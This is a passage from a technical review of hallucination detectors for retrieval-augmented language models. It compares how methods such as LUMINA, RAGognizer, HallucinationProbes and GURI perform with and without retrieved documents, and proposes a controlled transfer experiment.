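ReDeEP, LUMINA and TPA all assume that the retrieved documents are correct. Suppose the search returns an outdated policy page that says "14 days" when the current policy is "30 days". These detectors will tend to flag the correct answer if the model recalls it from memory, and pass the wrong one if the model copies it from the page. Other detectors that check whether the documents support an answer tend to do the same.

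Such cases are common in deliberately hard tests. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions it had answered correctly without documents. When given wrong or mixed passages, the model answered 20–32% of these questions correctly across three test sets. After training designed to make it trust reliable memory, it answered 66–90% correctly. An imbalance detector would therefore flag the trained model more often on these questions, even though it is more accurate.

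Documents that are merely unhelpful cause a similar problem. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort 50 of LUMINA's false alarms on RAGTruth by cause. It attributed 24% to vague or irrelevant documents, which left the answering model to use its memory or decline to answer, and 32% to wrong labels.

The opposite failure is an error made while using the page closely, such as giving laptops the 14 days that the page allows for opened software. The external-context score can then be high and the feed-forward layers may change little, so ReDeEP would tend to pass the answer. Among 50 hallucinated responses that LUMINA missed, GPT-5 put 64% in a category of summaries with generally low scores. Yeh and colleagues describe these summaries as mostly grounded in the documents but with some content that contradicts them, and recommend evaluating each task separately. LUMINA may rate the incorrect words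 in such a summary as suspicious, but averaging over the response hides them. CORTEX avoids this by scoring the whole answer by its most suspicious token.

### Whether the scores exist without documents

In plain generation, only half of most of these detectors remains.

| Detector | Document score | Memory score |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, SEReDeEP, InterpDetect | Undefined, since there are no document tokens to attend to | Works as before |
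| LUMINA | Needs a different comparison | Works as before |
| CORTEX | Always zero | None |

For LUMINA, one could compare the model's predictions for the bare question with its predictions when the prompt contains a random document. This would measure how easily irrelevant text disturbs the answer, which might be a useful sign of uncertainty, but it would no longer measure document use. Furumai and colleagues state that CORTEX is not intended for checking claims a model makes from memory alone. FACTUM does not apply either, because there is no retrieved source to cite.

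Memory scores can still be computed in plain generation, but they lose their original meaning. Every answer comes from memory, so a high score cannot indicate that the model should have used another source. LUMINA's memory score could still be useful because it is high when the model settles on a word late, and a model that is guessing "14 days" might settle later than one that has learned the rule well. An operator would need a new threshold in any case, since Yeh and colleagues found higher memory scores when they removed the documents. Neither they nor Sun and colleagues report how well a memory score alone separates true answers from false ones in plain generation.

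## The same detectors tested with and without documents

Most detectors in the studies so far were tested in only one of the two settings, so if a detector does better in plain generation than in RAG, the reason could be the questions, the generator or the labels instead of the documents. A direct test would apply the same detector to answers written with and without documents. Rathmayr and colleagues came close when they trained probes without documents and tested them on RAGTruth, but the layers, numerical precision and labels also changed. Several other experiments also come close.

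### How RAGognizer is trained

Ridder and colleagues designed RAGognizer to detect hallucinations in its answers as it writes them. Its training data follow the design of HalluRAG but use newer facts and more varied prompts. Four Llama and Mistral models wrote 18,492 responses to answerable and unanswerable prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the tokens that the passages didn't support.

An ordinary probe leaves the language model unchanged. RAGognizer adds small trainable matrices, called LoRA adapters, to the model and a small classifier to its middle layer, then trains both to minimise one sum:

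$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_t \ln P(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\sum_t\bigl[y_t\ln\hat p_t+(1-y_t)\ln(1-\hat p_t)\bigr]$$

The first part is low when the model gives a high probability to each token $x_t$ of the training response. The second is low when the classifier's probability of hallucination, $\hat p_t$, is close to the label $y_t$, which is 1 for a hallucinated token and 0 otherwise. For example, if a training response contains an unsupported "14", a prediction of 0.2 for that token adds −ln 0.2, or 1.61, to the sum, while a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.11. Training can reduce this penalty by changing the classifier or by changing the internal states so that hallucinated tokens are easier to tell from the others.

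With Llama-2-7B, joint training raised the AUROC for separating hallucinated from non-hallucinated tokens from 0.79 to 0.90. It also cut the share of hallucinated responses from 57% to 13%, partly because the model more often declined to answer. With Qwen3-4B, a newer model, that share fell only from 5.6% to 3.6%.

### The ConflictQA comparison

Ridder and colleagues then tested RAGognizer and ten other detectors on questions from ConflictQA under three conditions. The prompt contained a document that contradicted what models are likely to have learned in training, a document that agreed with it, or no document. The table gives AUROC in percent.

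| Detector | Contradicting document | Agreeing document | No document |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 95.4 | 98.1 | 68.5 |
| RAGognizer | 93.8 | 96.1 | 69.3 |
| HallucinationProbes | 85.1 | 97.4 | 72.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 84.7 | 93.7 | 66.8 |
| LettuceDetect | 93.5 | 96.6 | 30.9 |
| Perplexity | 82.7 | 81.3 | 61.8 |
| Semantic entropy | 70.2 | 65.6 | 61.6 |

All eleven detectors did worst without a document. RAGognizer, which was trained on prompts with documents, scored 69.3 without them, and Ridder and colleagues interpret this as partial transfer to plain generation. The evidence is weak, because MiniCheck, which is built to check text against a document, scored 68.5 without one. MiniCheck may have used its stored knowledge, or the wording of the questions and answers may have revealed some of the labels. RAGognizer could have benefited in the same ways.

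The definition of an error also seems to change between columns. Without a document, the labels can only record whether an answer is true. With a contradicting document, they must mostly record whether the document supports the answer, because MiniCheck scored 95.4. An answer that follows a contradicting document should be false, so if the labels recorded truth, MiniCheck would have flagged the true answers and scored below 50.

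A detector's ratings can also shift between conditions. Ridder and colleagues tested an entailment model that rated answers by their probability of contradiction. It scored 91.1, 96.3 and 61.0 on the three conditions separately, but only 73.0 when they were pooled. A likely reason is that an answer can't contradict a missing document, so false answers without documents get low ratings. When the same model used the probability of entailment instead, it scored 83.7 on the pooled answers. An operator whose chatbot answers only some questions from documents would therefore probably need a separate threshold for each case.

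### HallucinationProbes

HallucinationProbes, from *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025), performed best when tested without documents. It looks for invented names, dates, citations and similar details in an answer as the model writes it. Obeso and colleagues collected long answers to more than 20,000 prompts about specialist topics, famous people, court cases and published research. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and marked whether it found support. They also used short answers to TriviaQA questions.

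The detector applies a linear classifier to each token's internal states near the end of the network. A phrase gets the score of the token rated most likely to be wrong, since an error may affect only part of the phrase, such as the last digits of "born in 2002". The version in the ConflictQA test also trains LoRA adapters, with a penalty for changing the model's predictions.

The labels contain errors. They matched a person's judgment on 84% of 50 examples. In another test, Claude found 81% of the planted errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the detector still reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text.

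The detector's training closely resembled the no-document condition, since both used questions without documents and judged answers by whether they were true. This resemblance explains its lead in that condition better than the account from Ridder and colleagues, who attribute the lead to training that treats the model's memory as the main reference. The training labels came from web searches, so answers were checked against outside sources rather than the model's memory.

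HallucinationProbes is also an example of transfer from plain generation to RAG, the direction that matters most to an operator with an existing detector. It scored 85.1 when the documents contradicted the facts. A detector that only recognised false statements should score below 50 in that test, because the answers the documents support are false, so HallucinationProbes' scores mostly followed the document. This is some of the best evidence for transfer, although perplexity shows a similar pattern without any training. The probe may partly measure the high probability that a model tends to give to an answer it can copy from its prompt.

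On RAGTruth's question-answering task, HallucinationProbes, which was trained without documents, had an AUROC of 0.78 for whole answers. RAGognizer, which was trained with documents, scored 0.87. Neither was trained on RAGTruth. A probe trained without documents can therefore find many unsupported answers, but training with documents seems to help.

### Limits of the ConflictQA comparison

RAGognizer, perplexity and EigenScore used the internal states or probabilities of Qwen3-4B, and HallucinationProbes used those of Llama-3.1-8B. Ridder and colleagues don't report which model wrote the answers. If it was another model, these detectors had no direct information about what that model had not learned. This would put them at a disadvantage mainly when there were no documents, so part of the drop in that column may come from running the detectors on a different model from the one that wrote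 the answers.

Methods that sample several answers, such as semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT, were tested on only 100 prompts per category. With 50 right and 50 wrong answers, an AUROC of 65% has a margin of error of about 11 points. Semantic entropy's three scores therefore can't show whether documents help or hurt it.

The share of hallucinated answers may also differ between conditions, but Ridder and colleagues don't report it. A different share wouldn't change AUROC by itself, but a difference in the kinds of error could. With a clear document in the prompt, the remaining errors may be obvious contradictions, while errors made without a document are often plausible. They also assume that models have learned the facts in popular Wikipedia articles, but didn't test this for each question, so some documents counted as contradicting may not have contradicted anything the observer had learned.

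### OpenHalDet

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by scoring each generator's own answers. It tests 16 detection methods on 17 datasets with four generators of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Every method scored the same answers, which GPT-4o-mini labelled by comparing them with reference answers. Refusals were left out. Li and colleagues trained a new probe for each dataset, so the results show how well the methods transfer, not how well a trained probe does.

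The table compares detectors on TriviaQA, where the prompt contains only a question, and on RAGTruth. Self-evaluation prompts the generator to classify its own answer as correct or incorrect. MIND is a probe trained without human labels, and the semantic entropy probe predicts semantic entropy from the model's internal states for a single answer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B, RAGTruth | Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | Qwen3-14B, RAGTruth |
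|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| MIND | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment version | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Perplexity | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.58 |

Nearly every method did worse on RAGTruth, but the size of the drop varied widely. With Qwen3-14B, the score for self-evaluation fell by 0.32 and the score for perplexity by only 0.04. SAPLMA was one of the two best methods on RAGTruth for all four generators. However, Li and colleagues report a single score for RAGTruth. If their sample mixed its three tasks, the probes could have scored higher by recognising which task a response came from.

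An operator choosing a method from published tests needs to know whether the methods that work best in plain generation also work best with documents. Rank correlation measures this, and is 1 if the methods rank in the same order on two datasets and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The next table gives the rank correlations, calculated from the published AUROCs, between TriviaQA and three datasets with a document in the prompt. XSum is a summarization task.

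| Generator | SQuAD 2.0 | RAGTruth | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.92 | 0.36 | 0.61 |

The detector rankings therefore hold only partly, and how well depends on the generator. A passage in the prompt doesn't necessarily change the order much, since the rankings on SQuAD 2.0 and TriviaQA are fairly similar for every generator. RAGTruth's longer answers may affect the ranking more than its documents do. The XSum correlations are less reliable because many of the scores are close to chance and differ by less than their margins of error.

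The benchmark has two other weaknesses. Li and colleagues used the test data to decide whether a high score meant a right or a wrong answer, so a method that usually rated wrong answers as safer than right ones, with an AUROC of 0.3, would be reported as 0.7. This hides cases where adding documents reverses the meaning of a score, and an operator who kept the original interpretation would get the lower AUROC. The results for one method, HaloScope, are also identical for the two Llama generators on nine datasets, and at least some of these figures are probably copying errors.

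### HotpotQA with and without its documents

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, come closer to changing only the documents. They asked the same generator questions from HotpotQA with and without the accompanying Wikipedia text, and labelled its answers using the same answer key. They also showed that a probe works better on the tokens that state the answer, such as "30" in "You can return a laptop within 30 days", than on the last token of the response.

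These are the AUROCs for Mistral-7B:

| Detector | No documents | With documents |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the answer tokens | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.72 | 0.56 |

The probe on the answer tokens kept most of its accuracy after retraining, while the probability score lost more. The probe at the end of the question, applied before the model had written anything, lost the most. By supplying facts that the model lacks, the documents probably weaken the question-side shortcuts that Seo and colleagues describe.

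Orgad and colleagues also tested probes on datasets they weren't trained on. The probes rarely beat token probabilities alone, except when the training and test tasks needed similar skills. The paper's examples of such tasks include TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents and questions about film roles, all of which test stored facts. It doesn't list HotpotQA with documents or Natural Questions with documents among the successful cases. The datasets' labels record only whether an answer is correct, so the results can't show how well the probes detect unsupported claims.

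### GURI

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector called GURI that needs no internal states. Suppose the chatbot gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. The return period is uncertain if the tokens are "30" and "14", but only the wording is uncertain if they are "30" and "thirty". A score based on probabilities alone is the same in both cases.

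GURI takes the ten most likely tokens at each step and pairs each token's probability with a fixed random vector that identifies the token. A small neural network combines these pairs across the answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. Goldshtein and colleagues tested GURI on three open models, using HotpotQA and TriviaQA without documents and Natural Questions with documents. When they trained and tested it on the same dataset, it scored 0.76 to 0.86 without documents and 0.73 to 0.78 with them. The method therefore carries over well to generation with documents if an operator has labels for training.

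They also tested trained detectors, unchanged, in other settings. The table gives average AUROCs for GURI and for LOS-Net, an earlier detector that uses only the probabilities. The generator stays the same in the first three rows.

| Change between training and testing | LOS-Net | GURI |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA to TriviaQA or the reverse, no documents | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Either of these to Natural Questions with documents | 0.53 | 0.54 |
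| Natural Questions with documents to either of these | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Different generator, Natural Questions with documents throughout | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Both detectors performed close to chance when they were trained on questions without documents and tested on questions with them, or the reverse. A simple confidence score, chosen for each target dataset, averaged about 0.56 on Natural Questions, slightly better than GURI trained without documents.

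These results suggest that the detectors transfer poorly, but Goldshtein and colleagues point out that the dataset and the availability of documents changed together. A new dataset doesn't always cause such a loss, since GURI transferred fairly well between HotpotQA and TriviaQA, although the models answered only 25–30% of HotpotQA questions correctly and about 60% of TriviaQA questions. But because only one dataset includes documents, the experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from that of other features of Natural Questions.

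The labels add to the uncertainty. An answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer anywhere. A model given documents could therefore be marked correct for copying a passage that included the right words, even if it didn't answer the question. The open models also had to keep generating up to 100 tokens after finishing their answer, and a match in the extra text counted too.

### A controlled transfer test

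None of these experiments changes only the documents, applies a frozen detector and labels answers for both truth and support. An experiment that does all three could work as follows:

1. Ask one generator the same questions without documents, with a page that contains the right answer, with a page that gives a wrong answer, and with a related page that lacks the answer. Keep the instructions and length limit the same, because changing them can also change uncertainty scores.
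2. Label every answer for truth using an answer key. If the prompt contains documents, also label it for support. Report refusals separately, since their label depends on the definition.
3. Train detectors on answers to half the questions without documents. Freeze their parameters and thresholds, then test them on all four kinds of answer to the other half.
4. Train new detectors of the same kind on answers with documents and test them on the same held-out questions. The difference between the new and frozen detectors measures what is lost without retraining.

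The detectors should use the generator's own internal states and probabilities, so that a weak result without documents can't be attributed to a separate observer model. Measuring what the generator learned in training would also help. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) does this for TriviaQA by removing the document and comparing the log probabilities of the right and wrong answers. If the right answer's log probability is higher by 2, the estimated chance that the model favors it is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.88. If the model favors the right answer without the document but repeatedly gets it wrong with the document in the prompt, the error probably comes from the document rather than from a gap in training.

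The page with a wrong answer is the most informative condition. With the old policy page in the prompt, a frozen detector is tracking truth if it gives a higher hallucination score to "14 days", which is false but supported, and tracking support if it gives a higher score to "30 days", which is true but unsupported. If the frozen detector can't separate answers by either truth or support but a retrained one can, the internal states contain useful information both with and without documents, but the detector has to learn a different pattern for each setting.

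The main difficulty is collecting enough errors. Qwen3-4B hallucinated in about 8% of its responses when the prompt contained the answer, so collecting 200 hallucinated responses would take about 2,400 test questions. An AUROC of 0.7 would then have a margin of error of about 0.04. If a model departed from a clear document only 1% of the time, collecting 200 hallucinated responses would take about 20,000 questions.
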